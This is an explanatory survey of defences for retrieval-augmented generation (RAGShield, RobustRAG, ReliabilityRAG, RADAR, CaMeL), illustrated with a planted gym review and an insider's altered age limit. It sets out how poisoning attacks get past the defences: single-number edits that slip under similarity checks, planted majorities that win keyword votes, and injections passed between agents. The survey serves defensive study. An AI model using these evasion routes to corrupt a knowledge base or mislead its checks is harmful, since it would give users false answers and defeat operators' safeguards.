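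It may also need calibration for each generator. When Qwen 3.5 35B replaced Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell to 71%. Qwen's answers were longer and more cautious, which lowered F even when the answers were correct. The checks added nearly 15 seconds per question, although Giri and colleagues expect faster hardware to cut this to under two seconds.

### Where consistency checks stop

The failure on swapped facts follows from what the Trust Index measures. Suppose someone changes the swimming pool's closing time on the council's page from six o'clock to four. The generator answers "four", and the page supports that answer, so F is high. If no other passage mentions a closing time, C is high as well. P averaged about 0.32 for swapped facts in the TruthfulQA test. With F and C both at 0.9,

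T = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.68 ≈ 0.85,

and the agent trusts the false answer.

A second passage with the correct time would give the agent a contradiction to find. In another test, on 40 rules for writing secure software, the agent caught 58% of swapped facts, an improvement that Giri and colleagues attribute to contradictions between the altered rules and the others. But only 29% of its alarms in that test were correct, and a contradiction doesn't show which document is wrong.

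Agreement among sources can even favour the attacker. If the gym owner posts three reviews with the same false closing time, the council's page is outnumbered. Evidence like Fact2Fiction's could create the same problem on a larger scale, although Giri and colleagues tested only simple edits, not passages written to mislead a particular checker.

A checker needs knowledge from outside the retrieved documents to resolve such cases. For the Connery claim, knowing that Scoopertino is satirical would be enough. Braun and colleagues suggest using independent ratings of sources, which could supply that fact. Giri and colleagues suggest adding a database such as Wikidata to catch swapped facts. But the public can edit Wikidata too, so an attacker who knew a checker relied on it could try to change both the entry and the document.

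## RAGShield and the protection of the trusted source

RAG2RAG's value source is continuously updated, so some person or program must be able to write to it, and whoever controls that access can change the standard the Judge applies. Liang and colleagues describe no protection for this access. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026), a defence for government question-answering systems, proposes one borrowed from the software industry. The system accepts a document only if it carries proof of where it came from.

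### Forged amendments, insiders and outdated law

Suppose a national regulator publishes safety rules for swimming pools, and software copies them every night into the value source of the town's assistant. An attacker who broke into the regulator's website could alter a rule there, and the software would fetch the false text from the right address. A council employee with permission to edit the value source could change the rule directly. An outsider with neither form of access could submit a forged amendment and hope somebody added it.

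A forged amendment can be very effective once it is in the knowledge base. Yingyan He's 2026 master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, tested three forged amendments on a RAG system loaded with official guidance on UK building regulations. One lowered the required height of guarding at the edge of a roof from 1,100 mm to 1,000 mm. All 18 answers repeated the false value and stated that a 2026 amendment had replaced the original. The scoring rule still marked ten of them as correct because they also mentioned 1,100 mm as the old value.

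The source can also go wrong without an attacker. A faulty update might drop a line from a table or load a draft in place of the final text. If the nightly copying fails and nobody notices, the source will keep the old rule after the regulator has changed it. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) warns that outdated citations and missed rulings can seriously weaken legal arguments. Editions are easy to mix up even when all are genuine. Two questions in the building-regulations study asked which official document a value came from, and the system never named the governing document.

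Curators can also bias a source even when every document in it is accurate, for example by including one professional body's guidance and leaving out another's. A reviewer who checks only for false sentences would miss this bias.

Protecting against one of these problems can make another worse. If a lawyer has to approve every update, forged amendments are less likely to get in, but the source stays out of date for longer.

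### An honest Judge with a false rule

Suppose the real regulation requires children under eight to swim with an adult, and an insider changes "eight" to "five" in the value source. A parent asks the town's assistant whether a six-year-old can swim alone. The main retriever finds the council's page, which correctly says that by law children under eight need an adult. The Detective finds the same page and the altered regulation.

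Neither passage contains an instruction to the Judge. The Judge treats a national regulation as better evidence of the law than a town's web page, so it marks the council's page as removed for misstating the law. It also instructs the generator not to claim that a six-year-old needs an adult, and the generator answers that the child can swim alone.

The Judge's reasoning would have been right if the regulation had been genuine. A test for prompt injection would not flag it, and staff who read the Judge's log would see a sensible reason for the removal. Adding accurate pages to the knowledge base wouldn't help much, because the Judge would have the same reason to remove each of them. The Judge can at least compare a false review from the gym owner with the value source, but it has nothing to compare the value source with.

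The published Judge might not follow the regulation so consistently, because the passages it receives have no source labels. Adding labels would help it follow a genuine regulation, but it would then follow an altered one just as consistently.

### Errors that outlast a clean-up

Once the council finds the altered rule, it can restore the word "eight", and the Detective can retrieve the correct text for the next question. Finding the rule may be harder than fixing it, since the complaint will be about an answer, not a document. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, study how to trace a wrong answer back to the poisoned texts responsible for it.

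Correcting the live source doesn't change what the Judge learned in training from the historical knowledge, H. If the Judge learned from H that the age limit was five, it may mark the corrected regulation as misleading until the developers correct the training data and retrain it. The same applies to broader habits, such as treating any mention of a drug as encouragement to take it.

The council could tell the two kinds of error apart by rerunning the Judge on the same question with only accurate passages, including the corrected regulation. If the Judge still removes the council's page, the fault is probably in its parameters. If it now reaches the right verdict, the fault was in the text it received the first time.

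The next Judge can also learn an error in the live source through training. If developers build its training set from old copies of the value source or from past verdicts, the false age limit could return months after somebody corrected it. A dated record of every change would let developers exclude data from the affected period.

### The five layers of RAGShield

Patil published RAGShield in April 2026. It treats poisoning a knowledge base as similar to attacking a software supply chain, where someone inserts malicious code into a program that customers already trust. Software companies defend against this by attaching a signed record to each component, and RAGShield attaches one to each document.

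**Signed documents.** Before a document enters the collection, the software strips out invisible characters and hidden text. It then calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. The document's full record is

A(d) = (h, s, τ, k, t, σ),

where h is the hash, s identifies the source, τ (tau) is the source's trust level, k identifies the signing key, t is the time and σ (sigma) is the signature. The publisher produces σ from h, s and t with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The software rejects documents with a missing or invalid signature. It also rejects any document in which hidden content makes up more than 20% of the original.

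The signature doesn't cover a document's trust level, τ. Someone who could edit the records might therefore raise τ without invalidating the signature, unless the software recomputes τ from the source's identity.

**Trust-weighted retrieval.** The trust level is 1.0 for federal law and regulations, 0.8 for agency publications, 0.6 for reports by bodies such as the Government Accountability Office, 0.3 for public comments and 0.1 for unsigned older material. The retriever multiplies each document's similarity to the question by its trust level:

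score′(q, d) = sim(q, d) × τ(d)^α.

The exponent α (alpha) sets how much trust affects a document's score, and the experiments set it to 1. If the gym owner's review has a similarity of 0.90 and the council's page 0.75, the review ranks first in an ordinary system. With trust levels of 0.3 and 0.8, their scores become 0.27 and 0.60, so the council's page ranks first. Legal and medical questions also require a trust level of at least 0.8.

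**Tracking trust and checking for contradictions.** When RAGShield combines passages, it gives the combined text the label of the least trusted one, so an unreliable passage can't gain credibility from more trusted ones. Because an insider's document may have a valid signature, RAGShield also runs three checks on new documents, comparing their vectors with those of existing ones. It flags a possible contradiction if a new document's similarity to a highly trusted one is between 0.55 and 0.92, on the theory that the new document covers the same topic but makes different claims. It also flags a document that too few others resemble, or one that is far from the average for its topic.

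The generator's prompt gives the trust level of each passage. Citations in the answer include the source, its trust level, its hash, and whether it was signed, so a reader can trace a claim to a specific version of a document.

RAGShield serves an answer normally, serves it with a warning, or blocks it, and logs the decision. Patil also maps its layers to 15 controls in NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security measures for US federal systems. For example, checking hashes falls under the control on information integrity. The mapping can help an agency with an audit, but it doesn't make the checks more accurate.

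### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that the publisher signed this exact text, provided that the publisher's private key is still secret. Any later change to the text would alter the hash and make the signature invalid. But the signature doesn't prove that the text is true. It would still be valid if the regulator's own staff had mistyped the age limit before signing the page, or if an attacker had stolen the key or altered the text before the regulator signed it.

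Signatures stop forged documents and unsigned changes, but provide little protection against a compromised publisher, a dishonest insider or a publisher's own mistake. They also don't show whether a law is current. A repealed regulation still carries a genuine signature, and its timestamp shows only when the publisher signed it. To tell whether the rule still applies, the software would also need the date it came into force and a record of any later rule that replaced it. Signatures also don't show what curators left out.

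Patil also presents a formal bound on attackers who can't forge signatures:

ASR ≤ (1 − p) × ASR_baseline,

where p is the share of documents with valid signatures and ASR_baseline is the success rate without the defence. If every document is signed, the bound is zero, which is sensible. For a partly signed collection, it is misleading. As *PoisonedRAG* showed, a handful of planted texts can succeed among millions, so an attack's success doesn't fall in proportion to the unsigned share. If those few were the only unsigned texts in the collection, the formula would give a success rate of almost zero. An operator who signs 99% of a collection and leaves the rest open shouldn't expect 99% protection.

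### Five zeros and one failure

Patil tested RAGShield on 500 passages and 200 questions from Natural Questions. The table shows the attack success rate for six kinds of adversary.

| Adversary | Attack documents | No defence | Signatures only | All checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no signature | 15 | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Forger with an invalid signature | 10 | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
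| Insider with a valid signature | 10 | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Outsider who hides text in a file | 8 | 8.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Insider who knows the defence and adds false supporting documents | 20 | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| Insider who edits existing documents | 20 | Not reported | Not reported | 17.5% |

Signatures alone gave no protection against insiders, as expected. The comparison checks without signatures blocked every attack from the first five adversaries, so these results don't show that signatures add protection to the full system. A simulated version of RobustRAG, which has no signatures, let at most 0.5% of attacks succeed.

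The attacks were also fairly weak, succeeding at most 13% of the time even with no defence. One reason is that each adversary had only 8 to 20 documents for 200 questions, whereas *PoisonedRAG* used five texts for each question. Patil doesn't explain how the attack documents were written, and describes the corpus in one place as Wikipedia passages and in another as government documents generated from templates.

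The false-positive rate was 0.0%, but this is weak evidence of how the system would treat a genuine amendment. The insider checks skip documents already in the collection, and Patil doesn't report adding any legitimate new ones. A genuine amendment covers the same topic as the existing law but differs in content, which is what the contradiction check is meant to flag. If the regulator raised the age limit from eight to nine, RAGShield might treat the new rule as an attack.

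Patil simulated the signatures with a simpler method based on a shared secret, and wrote simplified versions of the rival defences. To estimate the harm to users, Patil took ten questions about taxes and benefits and compared the answers a language model would give with and without poisoned text, but didn't run the test automatically on a deployed model.

### The edit that left no trace

The insider in the last row of the table changed single numbers in documents already in the collection, such as "1788" to "1789". RAGShield checked only new documents, so it missed these edits, which affected 35 of the 200 questions. Patil reports this as the design's main limit. The change to the age limit in the value source is an attack of this kind.

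Checking old documents as well as new ones wouldn't have been enough. The edited passages had an average similarity of 0.9964 to the originals, well above the contradiction check's upper limit of 0.92, so the software would have treated them as near-copies. For the same reason, an insider might be able to add a new document that copied a regulation and changed one number.

Patil's main recommendation is to store a hash of each document when the system goes live and regularly check the document against it. This would detect the change from "eight" to "five" immediately. The check works only if the insider can't also replace the stored hash, so the council should keep the hashes where the people who edit the documents can't reach them. Patil also recommends rechecking documents against the official originals and requiring a new signature for every change.

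The comparison checks depend on the collection being clean when RAGShield is switched on. When Patil poisoned 5% of it beforehand, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time, and when 10% or more was poisoned, the rate levelled off at 12.9%. Patil attributes this to the checks that still worked. But 12.9% is close to the highest rate without any defence in the main test, so the checks may have had very little effect by then.

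A later version of Patil's paper reports that changing a number barely moves a document's vector, which casts doubt on the first version's claim that comparing vectors catches a change from $15,000 to $15,500. The new software instead extracts each number along with what it refers to, and looks it up in a register compiled from several official sources. On 2,742 passages from the US tax authority, none of 430 attacks succeeded, compared with 82% against defences that compare vectors. Attacks designed to evade the new software succeeded in 43 of 139 tests, mostly by expressing a number in a form it couldn't read.

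*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of defences for RAG, lists RAGShield under this version's title. No other group appears to have repeated either set of experiments, and Patil designed the defence, the attacks and the simplified rival defences.

### A test on building regulations

The study of UK building regulations offers separate evidence for the same idea. Yingyan He registered the hypotheses before running the attacks, and tested a filter that ranks passages partly by whether their file is on an official list with a matching hash. With planted documents in the collection, the filter cut attack success from 15.7% to 2.3% and raised accuracy on the targeted questions from 42% to 86%, without lowering accuracy on other questions. It did this by excluding unlisted files, without judging whether any were false. However, another setting of the same filter lowered accuracy on an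 unattacked collection by 32 percentage points.

The thesis then tests the case where a genuine amendment is missing from the list. Of 20 questions that depended on the amendment, the system answered 3 correctly without it, 16 when it was in the collection and on the list, and 17 when it was in the collection but not on the list. The filter seemed to do no harm, but only because the amendment bypassed it.

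LightRAG, the system under test, summarises documents into a graph of linked facts, and these summaries don't record which document they came from. The filter withheld the amendment's passages, but the amendment's wording still reached the generator through the summaries for 14 of the 16 questions where this could be measured. A false amendment can reach the generator the same way. For a value source, checking files when the Detective retrieves them may therefore be too late, and deleting a bad file may leave its claims in anything built from it. The thesis recommends authenticating and logging every document before the system indexes it, and including in each answer the edition and date of the rule it relies on.

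### Whose law and whose ethics

Even if a trusted source is perfectly secure, somebody has to decide what belongs in it. Liang and colleagues don't specify which country's laws or whose ethics their source contains. This choice matters in their abortion example, in which the Judge removes a passage recommending home abortion. Where the law lets patients take prescribed abortion pills at home, a passage recommending this under medical supervision could be sound advice, but a Judge that relied on another country's law would still remove it.

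Labelling each law with its country and dates would solve much of the legal problem, as long as the system knows where the user is. Ethical texts are harder because people in the same country disagree about issues such as abortion, and these labels can't settle who is right. If the value source contains only one side's texts, the Judge may treat the other side's arguments as misleading. Users would then see an answer without those arguments and wouldn't be told that they had been left out.

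RAGShield's trust levels have a similar effect. With α at 1, a public comment cannot score above 0.3, so any federal regulation with a similarity above 0.3 outranks it, however relevant the comment is. That is sensible for a question about a tax rate, but the minimum of 0.8 for medical questions would also exclude a Government Accountability Office report that criticised a health agency, while allowing the agency's own publications.

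The rules for unsigned documents add a less obvious bias. RAGShield caps a document's trust level at 0.5 if the only evidence of its origin is an official web address. Patil acknowledges that most government documents don't yet have the necessary signatures. Laws from a country that signs them would therefore rank above laws from one that doesn't, regardless of their content.

### One curated source or several

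A single source is easier to protect because the council has only one update channel to guard and one set of hashes to check. Residents know who is responsible for a mistake, staff only have to correct it once, and the Judge doesn't have to choose between conflicting standards. For a question with one official answer, such as the legal age limit at a pool, a second source may add only an older copy of the same rule.

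With several sources, an error in one can show up as a disagreement. Suppose each of three sources has a 5% chance of containing the same wrong age limit, independently of the others. The chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007,

or about 0.7%. But the chance that at least one is wrong rises to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. A Judge that follows the majority would make fewer mistakes than with one source, while a Judge that refuses to answer whenever the sources disagree would refuse far more often. An attacker who only wanted a refusal would have three sources to choose from.

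The benefit also disappears if the sources aren't independent. Three websites that copy the regulator's page will all repeat its mistakes, so the chance of a wrong majority goes back to 5%. Patil's register of numbers relies on most of its sources being right. When all three sources for a number were poisoned, the register's detection rate fell from 83% to 46%. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), another layered defence that gives weight to a document's origin, recovers the right answer only when planted texts are a minority of the texts retrieved.

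For law, using one official text per country seems better, with its dates included and an independently stored copy for comparison. For ethics, a majority vote among several sources would work poorly because it would hide the disagreement that using several sources is meant to preserve. On the abortion question, the Judge could treat the law where the user lives as binding and indicate to the generator that ethical authorities disagree. It would then not need to remove a passage merely for taking one side.

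## RobustRAG and other designs that limit the harm of a wrong verdict

A Judge can reach the wrong verdict even after reading a document carefully, because a document with a genuine signature can still contain a false rule. Some designs limit how much damage one bad document can do even when a model is fooled. RobustRAG, the defence by Xiang and colleagues, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. An ordinary RAG system puts all the passages into one prompt, where a command in one passage can change how the model reads the others.

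### Combining answers by counting keywords

A simple vote on the answers would treat "six o'clock" and "It shuts at six o'clock" as different, even though they mean the same thing, so RobustRAG's main method counts keywords instead.

Suppose the retriever returns five passages about the swimming pool's Sunday closing time. The council's page, a swimming club's page and a visitor guide all give six o'clock. A notice about holiday closures doesn't mention Sundays, and the gym owner's planted review claims the pool is closed. The model answers the question five times, reading one passage each time, and replies "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help. The software discards the "I don't know" from the holiday notice, which leaves four answers.

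The software then cuts each answer into keywords and short phrases and counts how many answers contain each one. "Six o'clock" has a count of three and "closed" has a count of one. A keyword counts only once per answer, so the gym owner gains nothing by repeating "closed" fifty times. The software keeps a keyword if its count is at least

μ = min(α × n, β),

where n is the number of answers left and α and β are settings. With α at 0.4 and β at 4, the values Xiang and colleagues use for long answers, μ is min(1.6, 4) = 1.6. "Six o'clock" stays and "closed" goes. Finally, the model receives the question and the surviving keywords, without any passages, and writes that the pool closes at six.

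The settings matter when few passages contain an answer. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3 and retrieve ten passages. If all ten produce an answer, μ is 2, and a keyword found only in one planted passage is filtered out. With only four answers, μ is 0.8, so "closed" would be kept and the model would have to choose between two closing times. A keyword from a single planted passage is also kept whenever five or fewer passages produce an answer. The published procedure for calculating RobustRAG's guarantee has no step for this case, although the software used to produce the results may handle it.

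A second method works better for long answers, where keywords lose too much information. The model predicts the next token separately from each passage, and the software adds up the probabilities. One planted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. If the leading token isn't far enough ahead, the software can use the token the model predicts without any passages.

### What RobustRAG certifies

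An ordinary test covers only the attacks that somebody has thought to try. Xiang and colleagues instead calculate the worst result that any planted passage could cause, even if the attacker knows the defence, the model and the question. They call a defence τ-robust on a question if

M(r′, a) ≥ τ for every response r′ that an attacker could cause,

where a is the correct answer and M scores the response against it. For short questions, M is 1 if the response contains the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. Certified accuracy is the share of test questions for which τ is 1.

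An attacker can write anything in a planted passage, but each passage can raise a keyword's count by only one. To certify the swimming pool question against one planted passage, the procedure starts from the four genuine passages. Suppose one of the answers also contains the word "winter". "Six o'clock" stays on the keyword list whatever the attacker writes, and "closed", which appears in no genuine answer, can't reach the threshold. The attacker can decide only whether "winter" makes the list, by raising its count from one to two. The procedure runs the model on both possible lists, with and without "winter", and records the worse result. If more than 15 keywords are undecided like this, it stops and records no guarantee.

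The table shows results for Mistral-7B, a small open model, with ten passages and at most one of them planted. Each row covers 100 questions.

| Task | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under prompt injection | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 81% | – | 71% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 71% | 72% | 38% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 61% | 62% | 26% |

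With RobustRAG, no single planted passage could make the answer wrong for 38 of the 100 short-answer questions in RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news. The other 62 have no guarantee, but RobustRAG still answered many of them correctly under the attacks tested. Without a defence, accuracy under the tested prompt injection was 5%.

The certified figure is much higher for multiple choice, partly because the software can use a simple vote. An answer is safe if it leads the runner-up by more votes than there are planted passages.

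The certificate is a way to evaluate a defence in advance. Calculating it requires the correct answer and a set of clean passages, so the council could do this for a list of test questions but not for a question a resident has just asked.

### The cost of isolation, and planted majorities

Answering from each passage separately loses information. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with GPT-4o-mini and no attack, RobustRAG's keyword method lowered accuracy from 77% to 71% on RealtimeQA and from 66.6% to 60.4% on Natural Questions. The average score for written biographies, graded out of 100 by a language model, fell from 81 to 61. Isolation also makes it harder to answer a question that needs two passages, such as one with the usual opening hours and another with the exception for a bank holiday. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into parts,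 but they didn't test this.

Putting several passages in each group recovers some accuracy. In one setting, groups of three eliminated a seven-percentage-point loss in accuracy. But a planted passage can then corrupt its whole group's answer, so certified accuracy falls.

The extra computation depends on how the operator runs the calls. Xiang and colleagues measured 1.16 to 3.65 times the delay of plain RAG, far below the 11 to 12 times that Zhou and colleagues measured. The delay was this low because each call reads only one passage and the calls can run in parallel.

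RobustRAG's guarantee fails once planted passages form a majority. If three of the five passages about the pool are planted, "closed" has a count of three and "six o'clock" has two. With all five producing answers, μ is 2, so both survive and the model cannot tell which is true. If the gym owner plants a fourth, the count for "six o'clock" drops to one. The counting rule then removes it, just as it would remove a false answer with that count, because it measures only agreement. In the tests by Xiang and colleagues, certified accuracy fell to zero when five of the ten passages were planted.

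Only passages that answer the question count toward the majority. If the retriever returns ten passages, but only the council's page and two false reviews give a Sunday closing time, the reviews outvote the page. A single correct source is likely to be common for local facts. An attacker who can plant as many texts as the retriever selects, as in *PoisonedRAG*, can also easily win the vote.

When planted texts form a majority and the attack succeeds, the operator can still look for the texts responsible. Zhang and colleagues start from a wrong answer a user has reported. They work down the ranked documents in blocks, checking which blocks make the model repeat the error. They then score each text in those blocks by its similarity to the question and its influence on the wrong answer. This can limit how long an attack lasts, but only after somebody notices the error.

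### Newer methods that look for agreement

ReliabilityRAG, a defence by Shen and colleagues, avoids most of RobustRAG's loss of accuracy by selecting passages instead of keywords. Like RobustRAG, it gets a separate answer from each passage. A second model then marks which answers contradict each other, and the software keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't conflict. If two sets are the same size, it keeps the one with higher-ranked passages.

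With GPT-4o-mini and no attack, ReliabilityRAG's accuracy on RealtimeQA was 76%, and its biographies scored 80. When the top-ranked passage contained an injected instruction, its accuracy on RealtimeQA fell to 70%, compared with 68% for RobustRAG and 49% without a defence.

ReliabilityRAG's guarantee depends on how accurately a model detects contradictions. If that model never made a mistake, the software would keep exactly the genuine passages as long as fewer than half were planted. The more realistic theorem allows at most one planted passage in five and limits how often the model may be wrong. With two planted passages out of ten, the model would have to report a false contradiction in fewer than one in 16 pairs of genuine answers. The model that Shen and colleagues used was about 91% accurate on a standard test of such comparisons and 70% accurate on deliberately difficult ones. Those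 scores include other kinds of mistakes, so they don't show whether the model meets this limit. The theorem also guarantees a high chance of success only when there are many passages.

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, presented a related defence at the International Conference on Machine Learning. RADAR gives each passage a label y, which is 1 if the software keeps the passage and 0 if it discards it. It then finds the labels that minimise

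E(y) = Σ_i [y_i F_i + (1 − y_i) S_i] + Σ_{i,j} M_ij |y_i − y_j|.

S_i is the benefit of keeping passage i, which is larger if the passage ranks highly and its answer agrees with the others. F_i is larger if passage i's answer contradicts answers that many other passages support. M_ij measures how well the answers from passages i and j agree, so separating two passages that agree adds a penalty.

The min-cut algorithm finds the exact minimum, but this doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Suppose two reviews claim that the pool is closed and only the council's page gives six o'clock. The reviews support each other and both contradict the council's page, so the exact solution is to discard the council's page.

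On RealtimeQA, with a DeepSeek model and ten passages, RADAR matched the undefended system's 75% accuracy when there was no attack, while RobustRAG reached 69%. When the top-ranked passage contained an injected instruction, RADAR was more accurate than RobustRAG (69% against 64%) but let more attacks succeed (11% against 7%). An attack designed to hide contradictions raised the attack success rate against RADAR by at most three points. But Shen and colleagues designed that attack against their own defence, so this test did not include an attack written specifically for RADAR.

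RADAR can also carry its previous answer forward as if it were another passage. This could help the council's assistant resist a burst of false reviews, because the new claims would have to outweigh the old answer. But it could also make a false answer persist once accepted. On 500 questions whose answers changed over time, injected instructions in the top-ranked passage succeeded 18% of the time against RADAR, compared with 87% without a defence.

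*RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) tests each passage by removing it. The model answers once with all the passages and once with each passage left out, and the software discards the passage whose removal most changes the answer or reduces the model's uncertainty. With five passages, this takes six calls, plus the final answer. The measured attack success rate fell to zero on Natural Questions, but the planted texts were simple rewrites of genuine ones, and Kumar and colleagues exclude prompt injection. If the gym owner posts two reviews with the same claim, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged. If the council's page is the only one with the closing time, removing it could change the answer most, and the software would then discard it.

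*PRA-RAG* (2026) also offers a formal guarantee, an upper limit on how far poisoned passages can shift the meaning of the combined text. *RAGSentinel* (2026) describes its method as certifiable too. Limiting the shift in meaning may give little protection against small factual changes, such as the edited numbers that barely moved a document's vector in Patil's tests.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions about actions

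While RobustRAG limits how a planted passage can affect an answer, other designs limit how it can affect a system that also takes actions, such as sending emails or changing files. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once a model has read untrusted text, the system should make it impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action.

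The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, divides the work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request, plans the steps and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by name, without seeing their contents, and ordinary software inserts the contents when it carries out a step.

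CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, builds on this pattern. Its privileged model writes a short program before the system reads any untrusted data. If a resident asks the town's assistant to email them the pool's closing time, the program might fetch the relevant pages, ask the quarantined model for the closing time and email the result to the resident. A hidden instruction in the gym owner's review can't add a step that sends the resident's details to the gym, because the program is already fixed.

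CaMeL also labels each piece of data with its source. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the software running the program attaches these labels, not the model. Planted text therefore can't make the model change them. Before each action, the software checks the labels against a policy. For instance, a policy can stop the assistant from emailing private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it. This addresses data leaks like the one EchoLeak made possible.

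These designs don't stop false retrieved text from producing a wrong answer. The closing time has to come from the retrieved text, which the privileged model never sees. If the quarantined model relies on the gym owner's review, the program runs as planned, breaks no rule, and emails the resident that the pool is closed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly note that when an assistant emails someone's schedule, an injection in the calendar can't choose a new recipient but can change what the email contains.

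The protection can also fail when one model passes text to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The coordinating agent treated text from a database as untrusted, then included it in a request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and followed an instruction hidden in it. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this with separate channels for instructions and untrusted data. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. The fix made the agents somewhat worse at completing their tasks, although the strongest models lost little.

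RAG2RAG passes text from the Judge to the generator in a similar way. If the Judge quotes a planted sentence in its free-text verdict, the generator receives that sentence as part of its trusted guidance.

### Assessing one passage at a time

Several of these ideas could apply to a Detective and Judge, but nobody appears to have tested the combinations below on RAG2RAG. The evidence for them comes from other systems.

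The Judge could read each passage in a separate call, together with the question and any relevant text from the value source. A hidden command in the gym owner's review could then change the Judge's verdict on that review, but not on the council's page. This would also stop a planted passage from steering the Judge's search for more evidence, as long as ordinary software planned the search from the separate verdicts.

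The Judge would no longer detect conflicts between passages. Software could detect them instead if the Judge extracted the same detail from each passage, such as the Sunday closing time. That works for times, dates and amounts, but much less well for a question such as whether a medical claim is misleading. A false passage could still mislead the Judge on its own, and several could outvote the accurate ones. Counting one vote per source would stop the gym owner from gaining three votes with three reviews, but the software would need a reliable record of who wrote each review, such as a signature.

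With ten passages and two rounds of searching, the Judge would need up to 20 calls instead of two. Running them in parallel would reduce the delay but not the total work.

### Verdicts with fixed options

The software could require the Judge to choose from a short list, such as "supports", "contradicts", "irrelevant" and "unresolved", and reject any other output. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend this kind of restriction when one model passes results to another. In their example, a model reads each file and reports only whether it contains an invoice. Text in a malicious file can cause the model to wrongly mark the file as an invoice, but it can't pass an instruction to the second model, which writes an email.

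If the Judge had to choose its verdict from fixed options, an attacker's words could not reach the generator inside a verdict. Software could also delete rejected passages automatically, and the Judge's mistakes would be easier to count. RobustRAG's higher certified accuracy on multiple-choice questions suggests that guarantees are easier to get when the possible outputs are fixed, although choosing from a list is also an easier task.

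A planted passage can still push the Judge towards the wrong option. The software can't detect this, since "supports" is a valid verdict whether or not it is correct.

Fixed options also prevent the Judge from giving useful advice. In the abortion example, no single label could express its advice about tone and personal details. The Judge could still write its reasoning to a log that only staff can read, but staff would have to remember that an attacker may have influenced that reasoning too.

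### Exact checks by ordinary code

A program can check some parts of a verdict without using judgement. If the Judge quotes a passage, the program can search for those words in the passage. If the Judge cites passage 4, the program can check that passage 4 exists and that its hash matches the stored one. It can also confirm that a regulation was in force on the date of the question. These checks give the same result every time, and no wording in a document can override them.

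They would catch an invented quotation or a citation to the wrong document, which a second language model might miss, but not a real quotation from a false document. "The pool is closed on Sundays" appears in the gym owner's review, so it would pass the quotation check. The check would also pass if the Judge quoted "closes at six" from a sentence that continues "in winter only".

The check takes very little computation, but someone has to write and maintain the rules. Strict matching can reject a correct quotation because of a different dash or a line break, so the program should first make spacing and punctuation consistent. Exact matching doesn't work for translated quotations or close paraphrases, so a model or a person has to judge those.

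### Sending unresolved cases to a person

When the passages conflict or a check fails, the system could pass the question to a staff member, who can use evidence the Judge doesn't have, for example by calling the pool. Of the four measures, only this one can correct a planted majority, and only if the software flags the case as unresolved. If every passage that answers the question gives the same false time, nothing triggers a referral.

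The main drawback is the staff time required. If 2% of 100,000 questions need a person, and each takes three minutes, council staff will spend 100 hours on them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, so sending staff too many cases could make the review worthless. Staff could reduce the load by recording each decision with an expiry date. One call to the pool would then settle every question about its Sunday hours until the timetable changed.

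An attacker could also abuse the referral rule. A single false review is enough to create a conflict, so the gym owner could force a referral for every question about the pool without getting a wrong verdict from the Judge. While a case is open, the assistant could explain that its sources conflict and link the resident to the council's page. This would be less convenient than an answer, but the resident could still find out when the pool closes.
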